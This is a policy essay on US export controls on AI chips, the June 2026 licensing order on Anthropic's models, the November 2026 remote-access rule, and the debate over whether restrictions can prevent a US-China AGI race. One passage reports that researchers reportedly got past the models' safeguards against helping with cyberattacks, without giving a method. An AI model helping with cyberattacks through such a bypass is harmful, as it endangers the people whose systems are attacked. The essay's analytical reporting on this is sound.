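# Whether sanctions can prevent a US-China race to artificial general intelligence

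## What the United States restricts, and what the restrictions are for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for it. Companies in the United States and China lead the effort to build it, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind the strongest AI systems at about 90 percent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

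Analysts disagree about whether such measures can prevent a race to AGI. In a race, each side develops AI faster, or with less care, because it fears that the other will get there first. Two countries can work on the same technology at the same time without racing. A laboratory is racing if it drops a month of safety tests because it expects a rival's release, but not if it releases early because its customers are impatient. Some analysts think restrictions are futile because technology spreads anyway. Others think they gain valuable time, and still others think they intensify the race.

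The United States relies mainly on export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the bureau refuses applications by default, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each sale. Switching between the two can open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled goods. Politicians and journalists often call export controls sanctions, a wider term that also covers asset freezes and banking bans.

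### Why chips became the point of control

An AI model needs data, algorithms, engineers and compute, the computing power that trains and runs it. Algorithms spread through papers, and engineers can move between countries. Compute is easier to restrict because it comes mainly from specialised chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can count, and very few companies can make the best ones.

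Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC depends on equipment from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. These five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy towards China in the Biden White House and was interviewed in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Only ASML sells machines for EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

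McGuire traced the policy to a theory that officials held in 2021 and 2022, before most people had heard of large language models. They expected the "scaling laws" to hold, so that models would keep improving as developers used more compute. If so, chips would largely determine who had the best AI, and the United States and its allies had strong control over the chip supply. Not everyone in the administration was sure of the theory. McGuire said he was among those who considered it a strong possibility but not a certainty, but he and his colleagues judged the policy worthwhile whether or not the theory proved right.

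American rules do not ordinarily bind a factory in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US control to listed chips made abroad with American equipment, software or know-how. The factory needs a licence from Washington to ship such a chip to a restricted buyer, even if no American company designed it and it never enters the United States. The rule works only as long as nobody can do without American technology, and McGuire thought nobody could make advanced chips without it. A law-journal note on the 2022 controls, *United States Announces Export Controls*, rests on the same premise, that all high-end chips in the world have some direct or indirect American connection. According to the National Law Review (2026), a covered chip remains subject to US control even after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

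### From one company to a whole country

Washington first used these tools against a single firm. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Huawei could still have TSMC make the chips it designed, so in 2020 the Trump administration extended the foreign direct product rule to cut off that supply. McGuire recalled that the purpose at the time was to hinder the spread of Huawei's 5G base stations.

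The Biden administration used the same method against China as a whole, but it cut off only certain kinds of chips, whereas Huawei had lost access to nearly all. The rules came out on 7 October 2022, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT. They covered the most advanced chips and the design software, machines and components China might use to make its own. They also restricted what "US persons" could do to support advanced chip production there.

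Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had explained the thinking three weeks earlier. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing, including microelectronics and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. In a passage reproduced in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, he said the United States had worked on a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that for advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

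Each later round closed a gap left by the one before. In October 2023, two rules tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said they targeted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". From November 2023, the licence requirement also applied to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad, such as those in Singapore. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that the bureau reaffirmed this in May 2026, after some doubt about whether it still applied. In December 2024, the government added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the same package controlled more chipmaking tools and greatly widened the reach of the foreign direct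 product rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more ambitious than controls on chips going to China, because it would have rationed chips to most of the world. It set the ration in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power equal to a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of that generation, has a TPP of roughly 16,000. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* gives the cap for most countries as 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s. Eighteen places, most of them close allies, had no cap, and small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap elsewhere. The rule also placed the first general control on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. None of it took effect in practice. The Trump administration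 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books for another eighteen months.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia had meanwhile developed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could lawfully sell to China. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200. A rule of 13 January 2026 put the December decision into law by moving the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, which Mondaq (2026) lists, were heavy:

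- a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export;
- the seller had to certify that exports to China would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed;
- the total computing power sold to China had to stay below half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer had to show how it would keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.

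A day later President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere, which in effect gave the government a share of each sale. The easing was also limited. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the same chips still faced a presumption of denial if they were re-exported from a third country.

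McGuire, who had helped to write the policy that Trump was undoing, called this record "incoherent". He is hardly a neutral judge, but the dates support him. Within nine months the government banned a chip, readmitted it and then approved a better one. The commercial result was small. Beijing resisted the purchases, and Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s altogether by its latest earnings call. Sales of less advanced chips in the region still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October.

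In June 2026 the government extended its restrictions from chips to AI models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers.

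Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards that keep the models from helping with cyberattacks. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and thought other companies' models had them too.

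The directive was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip firms about specific Chinese customers, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that two other features were also new. The department treated a model as a controlled item, and it treated remote use of the model as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software.

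The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted them for both models. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

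### The rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in data centres abroad. This remote access moves no goods across a border, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. The Congressional Research Service listed such third-party computing, older chip technology, materials and open-source technology as parts of the supply chain that remained open to China. The trade figures changed accordingly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China itself fell.

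A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this gap, still by controlling hardware. Anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or some twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. At 16,000 TPP per H100, the limit equals 750 chips, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed as a small order, and far below the tens of thousands of such chips that OpenAI has used to train and improve ChatGPT. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad to run applications and small experiments, but someone must now obtain a licence before it can rent a cluster fit for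 training a leading model.

Several provisions guard against evasion. Data centres that pool their workloads count as one, so an operator cannot evade the rules by splitting a large cluster across sites. If an operator will not identify its customers, the exporter must assume that they include restricted ones. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the duty also falls on operators who had no part in importing the chips. If they later turn their machines over to Chinese customers, the bureau considers this a new transfer that needs its own authorisation. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, like those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

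Separately from the threshold, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any use, because the US government sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

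The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act giving it power over cloud computing, but the bill stalled after passing the House. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau can impose every part of the rule without that law. The bureau also maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. It reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves.

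Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months and write limits on remote access into law. The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking exported chips. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to align their limits on chipmaking tools with American ones, and direct the administration to impose controls beyond American borders after a period of negotiation.

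### Coercion, denial, delay and prevention

In a classic sanction, one government penalizes another, names the conduct it objects to, and lifts the penalty when the conduct changes. The June order on Anthropic ended this way, although its target was an American company. The licence requirement was lifted after Anthropic made its commitments. The November rule threatens third countries with the same kind of measure, since the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion.

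The chip controls on China have no such exit. Sullivan asked for the largest possible lead, and Beijing could satisfy that demand only by giving up the contest. The controls are meant to limit what China can do rather than change what it intends, much like the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In practice, the distinction is less clear. When the Treasury complained that Lutnick had been slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. When a government holds back controls to preserve a trade truce, they become something to bargain with. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm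 jurisdiction". The distinction still matters for judging success, because a coercive sanction works if the target gives way. Nobody expects the chip controls to make China give up AI, so its refusal to do so is not evidence that they have failed.

Whether the restrictions succeed depends on which of three aims they are meant to achieve. *Denial* means that China never gets a capability. *Delay* means that China gets it later than it otherwise would. *Prevention* means that no race takes place. Success also depends on whether the capability is a chip or an AI model, because the United States can deny China a particular chip completely and still only delay the AI that China eventually builds with other chips.

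People who argue about the controls often have different aims in mind. Mallaby, who had supported the policy in 2022, began to doubt it in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an impressive model despite the restrictions. If the aim was to keep good AI out of China, the model was strong evidence that the policy was failing. McGuire said that DeepSeek had not surprised him, because the controls were always going to take effect gradually. In his view, a developer can build a fairly good model with few chips, but each new generation needs more of them, so a country short of chips falls further behind. The aim he was defending was to delay China's progress, and a single good Chinese model does not show that the controls have failed to do that.

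Neither man's standard settles whether there will be a race. Suppose that without controls an American company would build AGI in July 2029 and a Chinese one in January 2030, and that controls push the Chinese date back to January 2031. The controls have failed to deny China AGI, but they have delayed it by a year. If the American company spends that year on safety tests it would otherwise have skipped, the controls have also eased the race. But suppose that Beijing, alarmed at falling behind, tells its laboratories to drop their own tests, and that Washington hurries in response. Both sides then take more risks than they would have without the controls, so the policy has made the race worse even though it delayed China by a year. A race could also be avoided without denial or delay, if two governments with equal access to chips agreed to go slowly.

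## The case that restriction is futile

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in the Washington Post in January 2023. It seemed plausible then that they would keep the most advanced AI out of China and give the United States a big lead. His doubts began with DeepSeek. In March 2026 he toured four Chinese cities to promote a book on AI and had about thirty conversations on the subject in eight days. The next month he argued in the New York Times that the policy had failed. He thought restrictions could not stop China from building powerful AI and that the two governments should negotiate over its risks.

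Mallaby's position is milder than the word "failed" suggests. He told The Wire China in May that the controls do "slow China a bit". He would not give them up unilaterally, though he would consider trading them for a joint agreement to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise objects to relying on chip controls alone. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, goes further. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), he says he thinks the controls are strengthening the competitor that Washington wants to hold back.

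Taken together, the sceptics rely on six premises, which lead to three different conclusions.

Denial fails, because:

1. A rich and determined state finds other supplies.
2. Ideas and published models cross borders freely.
3. Better algorithms can take the place of chips.

Controls backfire, because:

4. Pressure from abroad creates a domestic chip industry.
5. The costs fall on American companies and allies.

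The delay is too short to matter, because:

6. A lag of three to six months counts for less than how fast a country puts AI to use.

Few sceptics hold all six. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast recorded in June 2026, Mallaby stressed that he does not share Nvidia's objection that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones.

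### Why denial fails, and what a leak proves

Growing demand for AI makes smuggling profitable. Chatham House compares the trade to the spyware market, where brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the business grow despite export controls and trade bans. Some supply did not require smuggling. In a spring 2026 debate with Mallaby, McGuire acknowledged that a Chinese developer could lawfully train its models on an American cloud service. Mallaby asked whether such a large loophole negated the policy. The November rule on remote access has since narrowed the loophole for data centres abroad.

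Mallaby saw at Huawei how a company works around weak chips. Huawei's phones probably have less processing power than they did four years earlier, so a photograph looks rough at first. The phone sends it to a data centre, which returns a better version later. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Mallaby that a data centre can also make up for inferior chips by using more of them, since it has room that a phone lacks.

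Ideas are even harder to stop. Chinese laboratories release many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can also learn from a rival's closed model through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Mallaby's example, an American company pays physicists to write and solve problems to train its model, and a follower can then question the finished model and train on the answers.

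Chatham House considers algorithmic progress a more serious problem for the policy than smuggling. Developers increasingly improve their models through better design and more efficient methods, and it credits DeepSeek's results to memory management and synthetic data rather than to the best chips. It expects developers to get around any single control, so it recommends several: limits on computing power, checks on who uses cloud services, and restrictions on who may query a model and at what scale. The June order on Anthropic and the November rule both resemble parts of that plan.

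These arguments make a good case that China will get powerful AI, but they don't show that the controls do nothing, and the sceptics do not quite claim that. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power, and Castro accepts that they have delayed projects and forced companies to use worse technology. Suppose Chinese companies would buy two million advanced American chips a year if they could, but under the controls they smuggle or rent 400,000. Despite widespread evasion, Chinese developers would have only a fifth of the chips they wanted. Measuring the effect of the real controls requires knowing how many chips those developers would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) face the same problem when they argue, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, that the gap between American and Chinese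 AI narrowed during three years of escalating restrictions, because even if it did, it might have narrowed faster without them.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued over this point with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Huang thought the controls could keep dangerous AI from China only if China had no computing power, and he said it already had more than enough for the models that Patel feared. Patel answered that any extra chips help a developer train a better model or run more copies of it, so no single threshold matters. He said a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. If Huang is right about the threshold, denial has failed, but Patel's point would still be a reason to delay China's progress.

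Better algorithms do not necessarily make restriction futile either. Suppose American developers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and a new method lets every chip do five times the work. If both sides use it, the ratio stays at ten to one. China reaches any given level of ability sooner, which makes it harder to deny China that level, but the Americans also reach it sooner. Efficiency closes the gap only if extra computing power no longer makes much difference, or if Chinese developers find better methods and keep them to themselves, though Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods.

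The sceptics have a better argument if Chinese developers mostly copy American ones, by distilling their models and reading their papers. China's lag may then depend on how long copying takes, and extra chips would hardly shorten it. In that case, the controls would deprive China of a lot of computing power without delaying its progress much.

### Whether controls backfire

Castro judges the controls by whether they preserve the American lead. Five years ago, he writes, Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. No company can plan a billion-dollar business around a supplier it might lose with the next rule change, so many Chinese firms invested in alternatives they could control. Huawei gained the most because the controls protected it from foreign competition. Castro grants that the controls caused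 delays, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success" if they end in a stronger competitor.

Nvidia makes much the same argument and has far more money at stake. Huang told Patel that the company had lost its once very large share of the Chinese market, that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that models designed for Huawei's chips would spread Chinese technology around the world. He also expected China to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has spare energy and empty, fully powered data centres.

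By December, Jensen Huang was addressing a Congress angry about smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Two days earlier, he had warned House members that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market", but added that not every sale should go ahead, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. Nvidia's public dispute with Washington is now about how much to restrict. The company even supports a law that would give the government explicit authority over remote access, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

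Nvidia would profit from every chip it sold to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the hearing of spending years raising profits by putting national security at risk, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). His financial interest is a reason to check his argument, but it does not prove him wrong, and companies that favor restrictions have financial interests too. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes the controls, cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, has been a driving force behind the Match Act.

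The same group reports Federal Reserve economists' estimate of the cost of export controls since 2010. The affected American companies lost $158 billion in market value and an average of 8.9 percent of their revenue, while the Chinese targets lost $18 billion in market value. These figures suggest that American shareholders bore most of the losses, but they do not show whether the controls worked, because Washington did not impose them to lower Chinese share prices.

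Restrictions also harm allies. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the day after the June order on Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model that it marketed on the promise of access without borders, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order probably changed the advertising more than the product. Still, it gave customers a new reason to consider these models. Chatham House blames inconsistency for much of the harm to allies, since the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around a policy that keeps changing. A steadier policy would avoid some of that harm without giving up the controls.

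The backfire argument is hard to combine with the claim that controls do nothing, because a country that can get all the American chips it wants has little reason to build its own. Patel asked Huang how Chinese buyers could want Nvidia's chips for being better if they could do just as well without them. Huang replied that people take the only option they have when they lack a better one. His answer is consistent, but it means that Chinese developers work with worse chips in the meantime. The controls may therefore hurt China now and help it later, and the balance depends on when AGI arrives. Patel was worried about the next few years. If AGI arrives before China's chip industry matures, the backfire will come too late to affect the race, but if AGI takes decades, Castro's worry is the more serious of the two.

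Castro's argument also depends on the controls having caused China's effort, or at least sped it up. When Dan Kurtz-Phelan interviewed Mallaby in June, he raised the Biden officials' answer that Xi Jinping had pursued self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls. Even if the controls did speed up the effort, lifting them might not slow it. Castro himself notes that when Washington eased the rules, Chinese agencies and industry associations often opposed a return to American suppliers.

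### Whether a few months matter

Mallaby thinks it hardly matters if the controls delay China by only a few months, because a country benefits from AI when it puts it to work, and differences in how fast countries do that may be larger than China's lag. He put the lag at three to six months in March and at eight by June.

Mallaby thinks many people in Silicon Valley supported the controls because they misunderstood the contest. The head of a major laboratory once told him that even leaky controls would be enough, since the United States needed to slow China for only three or four years. By then AI would be improving itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Mallaby calls this the "singularity delusion". However intelligent the model, a law firm that wants to use AI still has to win its clients' consent, protect their data from hackers and sign a stack of complicated agreements. In China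 he found companies preoccupied with practical uses, such as AI cameras that inspect the undersides of the fast trains between Shanghai and Beijing.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the fullest version of this idea in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion (the spread among users). Political leaders tend to watch the first two, but Ding argues that diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and reach their full effect only when other technologies adapt to them. Electricity, for example, succeeded early in lighting but raised productivity most when it later reached factories and appliances.

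Ding described three historical cases to The Wire China. Britain rose during the first industrial revolution as cheap iron spread and made early machinery possible. The United States overtook it between 1870 and 1914, although Britain and Germany were ahead in chemical innovation. American manufacturers were quicker to adopt machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the late twentieth century Japan dominated consumer electronics and important chip components, but it was slower to adopt computers across its economy and never overtook the United States. Three cases are a small sample, and none involves a technology that helps invent its successor.

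Ding's work also supports Mallaby less than it first seems to. Ding ranks the United States ahead of China at diffusion. When he sorted the indicators in global indexes, China came around the top ten for innovation but nearer fortieth for diffusion. Only 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Those figures are a few years old, and China may have improved since. Ding is also thinking in decades, and says in an interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) that a "diffusion marathon" will decide the contest. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he advises Washington to train a wider base of AI engineers and help smaller companies use AI, which a government can do while also controlling chips.

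The futility argument depends most on its premise about adoption. Smuggling, open models and efficient algorithms all help to show that China will get powerful AI, but not that the timing doesn't matter. Without the adoption premise, the sceptics have shown only that the controls gain a modest delay and have serious drawbacks, and a supporter could reply that the delay is worth them.

Yet adoption also takes chips. Mallaby acknowledged in the June podcast that a country needs data centres and power to run a leading model across its economy. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. He argues that this lets American companies serve customers on a scale that Chinese rivals cannot easily match. If he is right, the chip controls slow the adoption that Mallaby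 considers decisive.

A lead of a few months can also matter before a technology has spread at all. Patel's example was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Because an American company had the model first, it could hold the model back while other American companies used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

The frictions Mallaby describes arise mostly when users outside the AI laboratories adopt the technology. A laboratory that uses its own models to build better ones has no clients to persuade and few contracts to sign, and Mallaby accepts that the leading laboratories already produce a lot of their code with their own models. If this speeds up the leader more than the follower, the follower's lag could grow. McGuire thinks no advantage in adoption could make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months.

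If governments and laboratories shared Mallaby's and Ding's view, they would have less reason to race, with or without controls, because they would not need to skip a month of safety tests to win a contest that lasts for decades. Beijing may already see it this way. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that China discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, which a country racing at any cost would not have done. In the United States, the belief that the first to reach AGI will win everything is strongest at Anthropic, according to Mallaby. A laboratory that believes this has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is wrong.

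## The case for restriction as a way to gain time

Defenders of the controls want the United States to stay as far ahead of China in AI as it can for as long as it can, and they judge the policy by the size of that lead. They do not claim that China will never build powerful AI. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, doubts that controls can secure lasting American leadership but agrees that they can delay China.

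McGuire told Mallaby that the officials who wrote the rules thought AI would matter more each year in logistics, battlefield decisions and hacking, whether or not anyone called it AGI, so a larger lead was always better. They were not counting on self-improving AI to settle the contest. They also discussed managing the technology jointly with China, but rejected the idea because they believed they could get a lasting lead and doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith.

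Others want to use the time for safety work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the view of Anthropic and its allies that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if controls slow China's as well.

### Why the effect should grow each year

McGuire always expected the controls to take effect gradually and compared them to boiling a frog. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, writes in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that developers trained on two chips in 2012 and on clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. A country with a limited supply of chips can easily spare a few thousand for one model, but not a few hundred thousand. McGuire mentioned private estimates that DeepSeek's model of early 2025 had actually cost about $500 million, which a state-backed campaign could afford.

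He also argued that the cost of staying six months behind rises. To be six months behind, a Chinese developer must do today what the best American developer did half a year ago. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power now, and that this figure quadruples every year. A Chinese developer that can use 50 units is six months behind, because the Americans reached 50 six months ago. To stay six months behind, it needs 200 units next year and 800 the year after. If its supply only doubles each year, it falls further back:

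| | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run | Chinese lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 100 | 50 | 6 months |
| In one year | 400 | 100 | 12 months |
| In two years | 1,600 | 200 | 18 months |

In this simple model, the lag in years is log(*A*/*C*) / log(*g*), where *A* and *C* are the sizes of the American and Chinese runs and *g* is the factor by which American runs grow each year. The lag widens only because the Chinese supply grows more slowly. If both supplies quadrupled every year, the Chinese developer would need far more chips each year but would stay six months behind.

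McGuire also has to show that China's supply of computing power cannot keep pace with rising needs. He expected Huawei to make about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power at home to train a leading model in a reasonable time, unless the United States sold it a lot of chips. A developer could still spend two years training a model, but it would be out of date by the time it was finished.

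McGuire wanted Washington to act early because a ban on chip sales works slowly. If Washington waited until AI was plainly dangerous, the chips China had already bought would keep running for years.

Two things limit how much time the controls can gain. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes one in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Better methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, so a Chinese developer can fall further behind the leaders and still get each ability they had, somewhat later. If the ability is hacking, an 18-month lag gives American companies only 18 months to repair their software.

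McGuire himself raised the other limit, which is that Chinese developers can learn more through distillation as American models improve. In the table's terms, copying lets a Chinese developer get more out of 100 units than the Americans did. He expected China to keep advancing but the gap to widen anyway, and he saw distillation as a reason to tighten the other controls.

### One model or a whole industry

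Heim thinks the controls harm China's AI industry as a whole more than they harm any single model. He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it makes fewer of them at a higher cost and cannot try out many new ones. American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their leading models, and the rest for experiments and serving users. China can give one important project all the chips it needs, but that leaves too few for everything else.

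Heim therefore expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and did not think this would matter much. He overestimated the Chinese models, which were still behind in 2026. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek released V4 that April, its own researchers put it three to six months behind the best models, and the article judges the true lag to be longer.

Heim cares more about how many copies of a model a country can run. He compares each copy to a virtual employee and says the United States could run roughly ten times as many as China. But his own figures give the United States 77 percent of computing power and China 12 percent, which suggests a ratio of between six and seven.

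In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas proposes this kind of ratio as the main measure of the policy's success. He criticizes analysts for measuring what is easy to count and for praising or condemning the controls with every new event. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) and China 4.6 million. Because the American chips are better, the gap in computing power would be larger than three to one. However, his estimate excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad through intermediaries.

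Almost 60 percent of the Chinese total, about 2.7 million chips, were models that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Part of that figure was a forecast, and Washington blocked one of these models for several months of 2025. Still, much of China's supply in this count came from chips that Washington's limits allowed Nvidia to sell, rather than from smugglers or Chinese factories.

Harithas warns that national totals can mislead, since China needs only one laboratory that can keep up. He thought China could already gather about 100,000 chips in one place, as many as the largest American training runs then used, and could probably match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 later. He expects concentrating chips this way to stop working when a single leading model needs millions of them, perhaps by 2030.

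Heim and Harithas both believe that China can, for now, concentrate enough chips for a leading model. They disagree about how much this matters, which depends on how AGI is developed. If one laboratory can reach it with one very large project, an American advantage in the number of virtual employees will not keep China from following soon after. If it takes thousands of experiments first, the total supply of chips matters more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, takes the second view, arguing that a company with more computing power finds better algorithms because it can run more experiments, and that this advantage will grow as AI models do more of the research.

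### What Chinese executives say about chips

Several people at leading Chinese companies have described a shortage much like the one Heim predicts. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American computing power was perhaps 10 to 100 times greater than China's. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of computing power into research for the next generation of models, while "just fulfilling delivery requirements" used up most of what his company had (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

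Other companies ran short of computing power when they tried to serve customers or expand. According to the Asia Society, the Chinese developer Zhipu had to cut daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Tencent, which owns the WeChat app, spent 79 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, only 2 billion more than the year before. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company had planned to spend more but could not get enough advanced chips, according to Business Day's *Tencent to ramp up AI investment after chip curbs slowed spending* (2026).

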